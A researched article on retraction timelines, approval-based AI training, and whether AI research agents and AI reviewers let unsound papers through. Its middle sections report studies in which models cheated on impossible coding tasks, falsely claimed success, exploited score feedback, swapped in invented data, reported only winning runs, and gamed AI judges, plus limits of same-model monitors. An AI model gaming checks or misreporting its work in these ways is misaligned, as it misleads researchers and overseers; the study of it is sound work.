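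The most ambitious proposals are in *Maintaining the Reliability of the Scientific Record*, which the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine published in November 2026. The cell biologist Randy Schekman led the committee, which included H. Holden Thorp, the editor-in-chief of *Science*. According to LaLIST's *Les articles de recherche erronés devraient être rétractés plus rapidement* (2026), the report recommends that journals assess a complaint within 4 weeks, put a notice on the paper within 12 weeks and finish the investigation within 25 weeks. 文 (2026), in *NASEM敦促学术期刊更快纠正错误*, gives slightly different limits: most reviews finished within 12 weeks and nearly all within six months. In its guidance, COPE asks only for a prompt response.

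The committee also wants journals to look for problems themselves, such as by monitoring sites where critics post, and to disclose when they first learned of a flaw. Few journals disclose this now, so nobody has good figures on how long they take to act on a complaint. The National Academies' *Corrections and Retractions*, a summary on the project's website, adds that editors should judge a paper's reliability separately from the university's misconduct inquiry, while sharing information with it. It also calls for removing the stigma from corrections, which might make authors less likely to resist them.

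The National Academies postponed the report's release from 19 to 24 November to correct references that gave the wrong first names for authors. Their *Statement on Publication of New Report* (2026) explains that staff had added references after peer review without a final check. The cited publications were real, and the errors did not affect the report's argument.

C. K. Gunsalus, a research ethicist, told *Nature* that the timetable and the call for active checking were sensible and useful. She warned that some other advice, such as asking researchers to take responsibility for their work after publication, repeats familiar norms that are hard to enforce. The timetable is also hard to enforce, because the National Academies can't compel any journal to follow it. South Korea's six-month limit is official, yet most cases still missed it. The committee also recommends publishing how long each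 journal takes, which would at least let authors and readers see which journals are slow.

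## Why might AI tools trained on approval make errors harder to find?

Training an AI tool on approval could remove the errors that people notice and leave the ones they miss. Reviewers would then accept more of its work, and the remaining errors would take longer to find. This is still mostly an argument. Experiments on chatbots and small models have measured several of its steps, but none tracked how long errors lasted in published papers.

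### How approval becomes a training signal

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a large collection of text. Developers then train it on examples of good answers, and then on ratings of its own answers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this last stage. The model writes answers to a prompt, the company rates them, and training makes higher-rated answers more likely. Some ratings measure whether an answer is correct. Others are *approval signals*, which record whether someone liked or accepted the work before anyone knew whether it was true.

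People can't rate millions of answers, so developers often train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict their choices. Raters compare two answers, A and B, and pick the better one. The reward model learns to score answers so that the probability of raters preferring A is

1 / (1 + e^(B's score − A's score))

An answer that scores one point higher than another should therefore win 73% of comparisons. Researchers call the whole procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

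*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses an idealised version of training on approval. In this version, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(β × score), then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. β is larger when training pushes harder toward high scores. Suppose a user states a mistaken belief, and the untrained model agrees 30% of the time and corrects the user 70% of the time. If β is 2, training raises agreement to 76% when agreement scores one point higher than correction, and cuts it to about 5% when agreement scores one point lower.

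The same procedure can therefore make a model more truthful or less so, depending on what raters prefer. An answer with an error that raters can't see scores as well as a correct one, so training does nothing to remove the error. If the error makes the answer more attractive, training makes such errors more common.

The eventual verdict on a scientific finding can't replace these ratings because it usually takes years, and developers will often have replaced the model by then. They also need ratings for a great many answers, and most papers never receive a verdict. Developers can train a model on old papers whose verdicts are known, but the model then learns mainly about errors that critics found in human work, and can't learn from them which of its own new papers will fail.

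Some research tools already learn from quicker judgements. *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* (2026), a survey, describes a system called CycleResearcher, in which one model writes manuscripts and another, trained to imitate human referees' scores, supplies the reward. To check whether the writer had just learned to exploit the scorer, *CycleResearcher* (2024) had a separately trained model score the manuscripts. Its average score was only 0.14 points lower, which suggests that the writer wasn't relying heavily on quirks of the original scorer. But because both scoring models learned from referees, they may miss the same errors that referees miss. *AppliedScientist* (2026), which describes a system that revises papers in response to AI reviews, acknowledges that the process is unreliable if the reviewer rewards the wrong changes.

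### A worked example

Suppose an AI tool writes 1,000 papers, of which 300 are flawed. The flaw is visible in 240 of these and hidden in the other 60. Reviewers reject 90% of the papers with visible flaws but only 5% of those with hidden flaws. If they accept all 700 sound papers, they accept 781 papers in total, including 24 with visible flaws and 57 with hidden ones.

Suppose that training on approval reverses the mix, so that 60 papers have visible flaws and 240 have hidden ones. Reviewers accept 934 papers, of which 234 are flawed. The flawed share of accepted papers rises from 10% to 25%, even though the increase in the approval rate from 78% to 93% looks like a large improvement. If visible flaws are detected after one year and hidden ones after eight, the mean detection lag rises from 5.9 to 7.8 years.

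The example assumes that training turns visible flaws into hidden ones. It could instead fix them, as the last column of this table shows.

| | Before training | 180 visible flaws become hidden | 180 visible flaws are fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers with visible flaws | 240 | 60 | 60 |
| Papers with hidden flaws | 60 | 240 | 60 |
| Accepted papers | 781 | 934 | 943 |
| Flawed papers among those accepted | 81 (10%) | 234 (25%) | 63 (7%) |
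| Mean detection lag (years) | 5.9 | 7.8 | 7.3 |
| Total years that flawed papers stand | 480 | 1,830 | 462 |

The mean lag rises even when training fixes the flaws, because fewer quickly detected papers remain to lower the average. A longer average lag therefore does not by itself show that AI has made the literature worse. In this example, the flawed share of accepted papers rises only if more than about a fifth of the 180 visible flaws become hidden.

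Whether that happens depends on what reviewers prefer. If they like papers with hidden flaws as much as sound ones, the idealised formula keeps the ratio between the two constant. When training cuts the number of papers with visible flaws to 60, the number with hidden flaws rises from 60 to about 74, and the flawed share of accepted papers falls to 8%. For the number with hidden flaws to reach 240, training must make them four times as common relative to sound papers, so reviewers must prefer them to sound ones. Reviewers might do so if the flaw makes a result cleaner or more surprising, but nobody knows how often it would.

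The example also assumes that reviewers' skill stays the same. After the reversal, reviewers would have to stop nearly 70% of hidden flaws, instead of 5%, to bring the flawed share back to 10%.

### Five reasons AI errors may be harder to spot

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, published a detailed version of the argument in May 2026 in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026). The paper is about alignment research, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend. Some developers hope to hand much of this work to *AI research agents*, language-model systems that do research tasks such as experiments, analysis and writing. Bowkis and colleagues argue that these agents could produce convincing but false evidence that a new AI system is safe, even if none of them is trying to deceive anyone.

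They focus on tasks that lack clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed, such as deciding what an experiment implies about a system's future behaviour. People make undetected errors on these tasks too, but the paper gives five reasons why errors by AI agents may be harder to find:

1. Training on human feedback rewards work that looks correct, so the remaining errors are concentrated among those that reviewers miss.
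2. Agents may make mistakes that no person would make, and that reviewers therefore don't look for. For example, an agent might give a secret test a file name that reveals its purpose to the model being tested.
3. Agents that share training data and internal parameters may repeat the same mistake in many papers.
4. Agents can produce far more research than people, so an assessment may rest on a body of evidence whose hidden connections are hard to trace.
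5. Solutions for highly advanced AI may depend on arguments that people can't follow.

The third reason could affect the detection lag in any field. Suppose ten papers support a conclusion, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. If all ten depend on the same doubtful assumption, that chance could be as high as 20%. Replication and reanalysis expose errors partly because different people do the work. If the same model writes a paper and later checks it, agreement between the paper and the check is weaker evidence that the paper is right.

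The fifth reason has less bearing on ordinary papers today, because people can usually follow their arguments. Bowkis and colleagues accept that later research corrects mistakes in most fields, more effectively in physics than in psychology. But they fear that in alignment, a false assurance could lead a developer to release a dangerous system before anyone corrects the error. In most other fields, if the same argument holds, the likely result is slower correction.

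The paper makes an argument and reports no new experiments. It cites tests in which the model Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing such a task in 29% of attempts. Newer models have since replaced both. The tests show that models sometimes present failed work as successful. But the testers caught them, and Bowkis and colleagues agree that many current errors are fairly easy to catch.

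### A disputed experiment on persuasion

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on approval makes wrong answers more convincing. They had small language models answer questions about long stories, arguing for each answer, and write computer programs. People then had three minutes to judge whether each reading answer was correct and ten minutes to judge each program.

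Wen and colleagues trained the reading model in two ways, using either a reward model for that task or a general one based on users' preferences between chatbots. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests, because their evaluators had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

| Task and reward | Rise in human approval (points) | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
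|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. After training, the reading model's invented evidence was more convincing and its arguments contradicted themselves less often. The programming model made fewer of the common mistakes that evaluators looked for. Its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. These results roughly match the approval argument. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead of approval, the models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

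Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll examined the experiment's code and found serious problems. They report in ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the code cut the stories so short that about 87% of the reading questions were unanswerable. The reward model did not see the stories at all, so it could only judge whether an argument sounded plausible. The code also cut short about a third of the programming problems.

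Chandna and colleagues reran the reading task with the general reward, this time supplying the full stories and using a newer model that could reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, but it stayed close to chance when they shortened the stories again. They did not repeat the tests with human evaluators or rerun the other two settings, and they still consider the general risk plausible. But the original figures are poor evidence of how much ordinary training on feedback misleads people.

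The experiment may still apply to a narrower case. A referee without the raw data, much like a reward model without the story, must judge how convincing the account is. However, an AI research agent usually has its own data, whereas Wen and colleagues' reading model often had no way to find the right answer. The corrected run suggests that a model that can earn approval by being right may learn to be right.

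### What studies of sycophancy found

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, that flattered users and encouraged impulsive decisions. The update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal. OpenAI believes this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's forum, quotes the company's first explanation, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

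OpenAI released the new version because users in a small trial had liked it, although some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. User approval had clearly failed as a test of quality, but people noticed the problem quickly, probably because flattery was easy to see in everyday conversations. Far fewer people would see a data analysis that contained a subtle mistake.

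Reward models often score truthful answers above answers that agree with a user's false belief. Shapira and colleagues gave several public reward models prompts in which a user stated a false belief, with 64 answers that agreed and 64 that corrected the user. On 30% to 40% of prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. When the researchers had a model write several answers and kept the one with the highest score, sycophancy increased on those prompts and decreased on the others.

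Human raters' preference for agreement also seems fairly weak. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examines three collections of human comparisons. Raters preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and often the user was right. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained a small model on an AI judge's scores. Telling the judge to emphasise values such as empathy, rather than play them down, raised inappropriate agreement by 2.95 points, although the researchers had picked values likely to have that effect. Putting a matching user profile before the question, with no further training, raised it by an average of 6.97 points across 14 models.

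Approval training may not be the main source of sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy at each training stage in three families of open models, using three benchmarks. Before preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were afterward. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. Approval could still have influenced the models indirectly, because the example answers used in earlier stages may come from models that had already learned from ratings.

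In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) explain some of the disagreement by testing separately whether models shift toward a claim in the prompt and whether they abandon a correct answer when the user objects. They tested 13 versions of models from five lineages. Even models trained only to predict text shifted toward a claim in the prompt, and shifted further if it was attributed to a professor than to an unreliable source. But those models mostly kept a correct answer when the user objected without giving a reason. Every version with later training abandoned correct answers more often than the model it came from. That training included example answers as well as ratings, so ratings may not be the cause.

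Both behaviours could matter in research. A scientist who tells an AI tool which result to expect may get an analysis that confirms it, and people are less likely to look for mistakes in a result they hoped for. None of these studies measured these effects directly. Yang's and Yao's teams also tested models far smaller than the leading ones.

### Can developers simulate the later verdict?

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured the gap between immediate approval and a later outcome. The researchers trained one shopping chatbot on ratings a language model gave straight after a conversation, and another on ratings it gave after seeing a simulated outcome of the purchase. They then tested the chatbots with 200 people, who rated the advice from 1 to 5 before and after learning whether the product met their needs.

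| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after a simulated outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True benefit to the user (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share of users who regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

Users rated the two chatbots almost equally before the outcome, so their approval was no guide to which gave better advice. The experiment also shows that a simulated outcome can partly replace a real one in training.

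Science is a much harder case, because no simulator can predict which new findings will hold up. Developers could train a model on forecasts of whether a result will replicate, which are right more often than not. But a forecast is also an early judgement, and a model rewarded when forecasters expect its results to replicate could learn to write papers that they wrongly trust.

### How well does the argument survive its objections?

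Human scientists seek approval too, and the pressure to publish can spread careless methods, so the argument holds only if AI training favours hidden errors more strongly than scientific careers already do. That is plausible, because developers can adjust a model on a huge number of ratings before release, and every user then gets a model with the same habits. In his 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Joe Carlsmith adds that people often have good evidence that a colleague is honestly trying to do good research, but they have less evidence of that kind about an AI system.

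One advantage of AI is that developers can retrain or withdraw a model once they know about a fault, as OpenAI did within days, whereas behavioural scientists continued for decades to use samples that were too small. None of the studies above compared how long errors by AI systems and by human scientists go undetected, so the relative size of the problem is unknown.

Developers can also train AI tools on direct checks of correctness instead of approval, where such checks exist. A computer can verify a formal proof or run a program's tests, so the concern about approval training applies much less to mathematics and much of programming, provided that the check covers what matters. Wen and colleagues' programming reward was also an automatic check, but it used only the two easiest tests. For an empirical paper, a program can check whether the code reproduces the printed numbers, but usually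 not whether the comparison was fair or the sample representative. Bowkis and colleagues point out that even research tasks that seem clear-cut involve many such judgements.

Carlsmith's main reply is that evaluation can improve. He thinks people already evaluate experimental science fairly well because they can test its predictions. He expects companies to invest heavily in better evaluation, since unreliable work would limit AI's commercial use in many fields. AI systems could also help by criticising each other's work or by splitting a difficult judgement into easier ones. He is less optimistic about conceptual research, such as philosophy or long-range forecasting, where people can only think and argue about the answer.

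Carlsmith has better grounds for trusting experimental science to correct its errors eventually than for trusting its judgement at the time of publication, since referees accepted the papers that later failed to replicate. AI training depends on the early judgement. Carlsmith himself notes that training on results that take a long time to arrive is slow and leaves developers with few examples.

Better early judgements may still be possible. *PaperCritic* (2026) trains *AI reviewers*, language models that score or comment on papers as a referee would, to assess whether a paper is sound instead of how appealing it is overall. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that splitting a judgement into parts will be enough, because some parts will still be difficult to judge and the errors in them may be related. They suggest testing oversight methods on finished research projects whose results the AI has not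 seen. The answers are already known, so researchers could find out which errors reviewers miss without waiting years.

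## Do AI research agents and AI reviewers let unsound work through?

In tests, AI research agents have produced papers with flaws that a reader can't see in the text, and AI reviewers have given high scores to weak papers. The studies below measured whether errors get past the first check, not how many years it then takes a later reader to find them. Their results therefore bear more on how many errors enter the literature than on how long they stay there.

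### Flaws that the paper doesn't show

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested two open-source agents, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, for four flaws. Each agent can take a machine-learning project from an idea to a finished paper. The researchers invented the test task, sorting strings of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, so it could not have appeared in either agent's training text.

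The first was choosing easy tests. The agents had to pick 4 of 20 datasets. The names didn't indicate difficulty, but each dataset was listed with the best score so far, and a high score meant an easy dataset. Agent Laboratory mostly ignored difficulty, taking the first four datasets on the list in 82% of the runs where it chose any. The AI Scientist v2 made 47% of its choices from the easiest of five difficulty levels, compared with 18% when the scores were left out.

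To check whether the agents used the test answers during training, Luo and colleagues flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels at random. A program trained without those answers could then score no more than about 80% or 70%. Neither agent appeared to use the answers in its 20 runs. But in two runs of Agent Laboratory and five of The AI Scientist v2, the agent replaced the supplied data with a smaller or invented dataset, and it did not always disclose this in the resulting paper. Four of those five AI Scientist v2 runs reported accuracy of 97% or more.

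The third test gave the agents two equally valid measures of accuracy, one of which made the results look better. Neither agent consistently chose that one. Agent Laboratory's choice depended on which measure the instructions listed first. In 16 of 40 runs, The AI Scientist v2 reported neither measure and used its own instead.

The fourth flaw, selective reporting, was the most serious. Both agents run many experiments and use a built-in scoring step to decide which one to pursue or report. Researchers are supposed to make that choice without looking at the test results, because the highest of many test scores is partly luck. Luo and colleagues took five experiments from each of 20 projects and ranked them by their results on data other than the test data. They then assigned the test scores in reverse order, so that the top-ranked experiment had the worst test score. If the scoring step had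 ignored test scores, its choices would have stayed the same.

| | Best experiment chosen, original scores | Best experiment chosen, reversed scores | Worst experiment chosen, original scores | Worst experiment chosen, reversed scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory | 78.5% | 43.5% | 1% | 10% |
| The AI Scientist v2 | 82% | 31.5% | 0% | 49% |

Reporting only the winning experiment is much like p-hacking, and a reader who sees only that experiment can't detect it. Luo and colleagues asked a language model to look for each flaw in 200 projects, half of which had it. They had inserted some of the rarer flaws by hand. The model was right 51% of the time when it saw only the paper, which is about chance, and 74% of the time when it also had the agent's logs and code. Carlisle similarly found far more false data at *Anaesthesia* once he had the patient spreadsheets.

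Even with the logs, the model missed 22% of the flawed projects and wrongly flagged 30% of the others. If 100 of 1,000 papers were flawed, it would flag 78 of them along with 270 sound ones, so a person would still have to check the flagged papers. A newer model would probably do better, but it couldn't recover discarded experiments from a paper that doesn't mention them. Both agents used models that are now old, so the rates are weak evidence about today's agents.

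A reader with the logs could find such a flaw on the day of publication, but otherwise it may stay hidden until someone repeats the work. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 24 automated research systems and found that 83% had released their code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run.

### Can agents be trusted when a test measures their success?

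Two experiments at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave agents a problem with a measurable answer. The first, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026), asked agents to train a strong model using only a weaker model's unreliable labels. A method scored 0 if the strong model did no better than the weaker one, and 1 if it did as well as a model trained on correct labels. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning older methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days.

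The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and coding data, but another worked on mathematics and not on coding. When the researchers tried one of the top methods in Anthropic's own production training, it improved the result by only 0.5 points, which was within the noise. They suspect they had adapted it poorly.

The agents could submit answers as often as they liked and see the score each time, and they exploited this. Some trained the same method from many random starting points and kept the luckiest result. Others worked out the correct answers to individual test questions from small changes in the score. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found others.

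Luck alone can produce an impressive result. Suppose a method's true score is 0.50, and random variation between runs has a standard deviation of 0.05. The best of 100 runs will score about 0.63 on average. A paper that reported only that run would overstate the method's score, even if it described the run accurately. A few new runs would expose the error.

The second experiment, in August 2026, had stricter controls. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents look for ways to reduce ten faults, such as deception and sycophancy, in small language models. The agents never saw the test questions, and the researchers kept one further benchmark for each fault completely hidden. Each agent had to describe its method before it saw the result, and a monitor checked the description against the code.

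For all ten faults, the top-ranked method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. A monitor that reviewed the full records afterwards found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In most of these, the agent had rerun a method hoping for a higher score, and none became a reported result. The true rate could be higher, because the monitor and the agents were the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, and could share blind spots. Chen and colleagues also say their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

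One possible side effect did get past the automatic checks. The experiment rejected any method that clearly damaged a model's general abilities, but on the instruction-following test, a drop counted as clear only if it exceeded roughly 11 to 13 points. Scores on that test fell for all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases, and every method passed. If the methods had no effect and the ten results were independent, the chance that all ten would fall is about one in a thousand. Chen and colleagues report the drops, but someone who saw only that the methods passed would not know about them.

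In this kind of research, a new test can expose a false result within days rather than years. But someone has to run a test that the agents have not been able to practise on, and few papers get one in fields where new data are expensive.

### What AI reviewers reward

Agents4Science, an online conference in October 2025, required every paper to have an AI system as its main author and also used AI reviewers. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) reports that three models scored each of the 253 complete submissions from 1 to 6. GPT-5 gave an average score of 2.30, Claude Sonnet 4 gave 3.0 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 4.23. The average correlation between pairs of reviewers was 0.48, so one model's scores accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in another's.

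The 79 papers whose AI scores averaged at least 4 went to human experts, who did not see the AI reviews. The organisers accepted 48. Across the 79 papers, GPT-5's scores differed from the expert's by 0.91 points on average, Claude's by 1.09 and Gemini's by 2.73. Choosing papers by their AI scores favours those that the models overrated, so a generous AI reviewer may look less accurate here than it would across all 253 papers. No expert assessed the other 174, so nobody knows how many good papers the AI reviewers turned away.

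The AI reviewers were good at spotting contradictions within a paper. One caught a statistic given as 0.0148 in the text and 0.005 in a table. They were less reliable at noticing what a paper left out. Gemini called one submission "technically flawless", while the human expert suspected its authors had either not finished the experiments or shown only the favourable ones.

AI reviewers also seem to prefer AI-written papers. In *LLM-REVal*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) took 100 human papers submitted to ICLR, a leading AI conference, and had an AI system write 100 more on the same topics. Their AI reviewer accepted 78% of the AI-written papers and 49% of the human ones. A model had predicted the results in the AI-written papers without running any experiments. In similar tests, AI reviewers have often accepted fabricated papers.

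Li and colleagues showed human judges the 15 pairs in which the AI reviewer most strongly favoured the AI-written paper. The judges preferred the human-written paper in 57% of their comparisons and the AI-written one in 33%, so the AI-written papers were not obviously better. The main experiment used related models to write and review, but reviewers built on three other model families also favoured AI-written papers.

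The preference is partly for style. When Li and colleagues had a model reword 40% of the text in low-scoring human papers without changing the content, the average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94, just short of the acceptance threshold of 6. *Style over Substance?* (2026) also found that wording can change an AI reviewer's verdict when the research stays the same.

Other audits that Ding and colleagues collected found that AI reviewers reward confident overclaiming and penalise authors who discuss risks. Some models also praise papers much more often than human reviewers do. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) searched reviews of ICLR papers for phrases such as "highly recommend" and "significant contribution". These phrases appeared in 47 of 50 reviews by a Llama model, 21 of 50 by Qwen, 16 of 50 by GPT and 44 of 192 by humans.

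This bias could lengthen the detection lag because papers that overstate their evidence would be more likely to get published, and papers that criticise earlier work might be less likely to. Li and colleagues found that the AI reviewer gave lower scores to human-written papers with more negative words in their abstracts, such as words about bias or risk. Failed replications and critiques also use such words, but these studies did not test how AI reviewers treat them.

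### How much reviewing does AI already do?

Conferences have started to use AI openly in peer review. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) describes a trial at ICLR 2025 in which an AI system commented on reviewers' drafts. The trial covered more than 20,000 reviews, and 27% of the reviewers who received comments revised their reviews. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that AAAI, another large AI conference, went further in 2026 and gave each of 22,977 papers one clearly labelled AI review alongside the human ones. It produced all the AI reviews in less than a day.

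In a survey, authors and committee members at AAAI preferred the AI reviews to the human ones on technical accuracy. This is encouraging, but it is a measure of approval, since respondents could not rate a review on errors they had missed themselves.

Some reviewers also use AI on their own. *Sem-Detect* (2026) ran two detectors on reviews of about 600 ICLR 2026 papers, and both suggest that more than half of the reviews involved AI. Estimates of how many were fully AI-generated depend heavily on the detector. One classed 24% of the reviews as fully AI-generated and 32% as human reviews that AI had polished, while the other gave 5% and 61%.

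AI-assisted reviewing has had a small measured effect on decisions. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) cites an earlier analysis that found at least 15.8% of ICLR reviews were AI-assisted. These reviews gave scores about 0.14 points higher than human reviews of the same paper, and they raised its probability of acceptance by 3.1%. The analysis did not show whether the additional accepted papers were unsound.

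### When the reviewer's score is the agent's reward

A biased reviewer does more harm when a research agent learns from its scores, as CycleResearcher's writer does. Ding and colleagues point out that The AI Scientist also uses its own automated reviewer to decide which papers to keep. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an AI judge's score as a sum:

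score = true quality + bias + noise

The bias term covers whatever the judge rewards besides quality, such as length, flattery or a statement that the work is correct. An agent can raise its score by increasing either the quality or the bias term, and improving the phrasing usually takes less work than running a better experiment.

Suppose an agent writes ten drafts and keeps the one that a judge scores highest. Each score is the sum of the draft's quality and the judge's bias, with no noise. Quality and bias vary independently between drafts, with standard deviations of 0.5 points and 1 point. On average, the winning draft will score about 1.7 points above the mean, but only about 0.3 points of that comes from better quality, so the score exaggerates the improvement fivefold. Training the agent on the judge's scores can widen this gap, because the agent learns to write every draft in the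 style that the judge favours, and quality may stop improving or fall.

*OPD Before RL* (2026) measured this effect outside scientific publishing. A model trained on an AI judge's scores increasingly claimed that its answers met the grading criteria, even when they lacked the required derivation or explanation, and the judge often accepted these claims. When a judge regraded the same answers with instructions not to reward such claims, the average score fell from 0.83 to 0.42.

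Li and colleagues had a model revise 22 AI-written papers that an AI reviewer had rejected, using the reviews but without training the writer. The first revision raised the papers' average score from 5.79 to 6.09, and after a second round the reviewer had accepted all of them. Human judges checked 230 complaints from the first reviews and found that 56 could not be fixed by rewriting. The first revision had improved the papers on 81 of the other 174. The average score therefore passed the acceptance threshold while nearly two-thirds of the complaints remained.

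Ding and colleagues note that using several models as reviewers helps only as far as their biases differ. A more reliable remedy is a check that the agent can't influence, such as a new measurement or a test on hidden data. Without such a check, a journal that used a similar AI reviewer would probably miss the same faults as the agent's own reviewer. No study has yet followed such papers after publication to see how long readers take to find the faults.

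### Do human reviewers catch more?

Human reviewers miss most errors too. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?* (2008), Schroter, Black and colleagues inserted nine major errors into each of three papers and sent them to 607 reviewers for the medical journal *BMJ*. The reviewers found an average of 2.58 errors (29%) in the first paper and about three in the last, and training made little difference.

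If three such reviewers read the same paper and missed errors independently of each other, together they would find about 64% of the errors. In practice they would probably find fewer, because errors that are hard for one person to spot are often hard for others.

The language model that audited Luo and colleagues' projects detected 47% of the flaws from the paper alone, while the *BMJ* reviewers detected 29%. These rates aren't directly comparable, because the researchers told the model which flaw to look for and the reviewers had no such hint. The model also reported that flaw in 44% of the projects that did not have it. No study here gave human and AI reviewers the same papers with the same planted errors, so it isn't clear which would miss more.

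Reviewers also notice different things. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* cites a comparison in which GPT-4's comments overlapped with a human reviewer's by 31% for papers at *Nature* journals and 39% at ICLR, about the same as the overlap between two human reviewers. An AI reviewer could so add about as many new points as another person would.

That benefit may shrink if journals, authors and readers come to rely on the same few models, because many of the people who check a paper later could then miss the same errors the journal missed.

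## Does AI add unsound papers faster than they can be checked?

AI has helped authors write many more papers, and references to works that don't exist have become far more common since 2023. Nobody has yet measured whether AI has increased the number of unsound findings. If it has, and critics don't find them faster, the number of undetected ones will grow for years.

### The arithmetic of a backlog

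When the flow of papers is steady, the size of the backlog is

undetected unsound papers = unsound papers added each year × average years until detection

If journals publish 10,000 unsound papers a year and critics take an average of three years to expose one, 30,000 remain undetected at any time.

| Added each year | Average years until detection | Undetected papers |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 | 30,000 |
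| 20,000 | 3 | 60,000 |
| 10,000 | 5 | 50,000 |
| 20,000 | 5 | 100,000 |

The backlog takes time to reach its new level. Suppose the number of unsound papers added each year doubles to 20,000, and each new one takes exactly five years to expose instead of three. For the first three years, critics still expose 10,000 older papers a year, so the backlog grows from 30,000 to 60,000. In the fourth and fifth years they expose none, and the backlog reaches 100,000, though anyone who counted only exposed papers would think the literature had improved.

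The formula has two independent factors, but a larger inflow can lengthen the lag. If critics can check 12,000 suspect papers a year and 15,000 arrive, the queue grows by 3,000 a year. After four years it contains 12,000 papers, so a new one waits a year before anyone checks it.

The formula also assumes that someone eventually exposes every unsound paper. If critics exposed 2,000 of each year's 10,000 unsound papers after three years and never exposed the other 8,000, the backlog would keep growing, reaching 86,000 ten years after such papers began to appear. This case is probably closer to the truth, because journals retract so few papers.

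### More papers, or more unsound papers?

The clearest evidence that more papers are coming in is from arXiv, the largest server for preprints, which are papers that authors post without waiting for peer review. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Monthly submissions roughly doubled over the first eight years, then roughly doubled again in the next two.

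On 1 October 2026 arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month, as a stopgap while it improves its moderation. October still brought a record 42,152 submissions, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). Presumably few people had been submitting more than two papers a month, and a team with several papers can divide them among its members. In May arXiv had announced one-year bans for authors who submit careless AI-written work, but a critic quoted in Inside Higher Ed's *Ban on Authors Who Submit AI Content “Welcome but Unenforceable”* (2026) doubted that arXiv's staff could police so many submissions.

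These counts include papers that moderators reject, and they don't show how many of the rest are unsound. In a blog post criticising the cap, Avasthi (2026) argues that researchers with AI tools and automated laboratories can now get from a question to a result in days, and that the cap holds back sound work too. AI is probably increasing the output of both careful and careless authors.

Even so, a growing literature can add more unsound papers while becoming more reliable. Suppose 10% of 100,000 papers are unsound, or 10,000 papers. If output doubles and the unsound share falls to 6%, a reader is less likely to pick an unsound paper, but there are 12,000 to find. The share would have to fall to 5% to keep the number at 10,000.

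Some of the new papers are more likely than most to be wrong. Gault (2026) reports that arXiv is receiving more "thin papers of narrow scope" and more sets of papers that split one study into several. Public health surveys are well suited to such papers because anyone can download data on hundreds of habits, blood measurements and illnesses. With 100 possible causes and 50 illnesses, an author can test 5,000 pairs. If none of the links were real, about 250 would be statistically significant at the usual 5% threshold, and a language model could write up each one as a separate paper. A referee who saw only one of these papers would have no sign that the result was a fluke.

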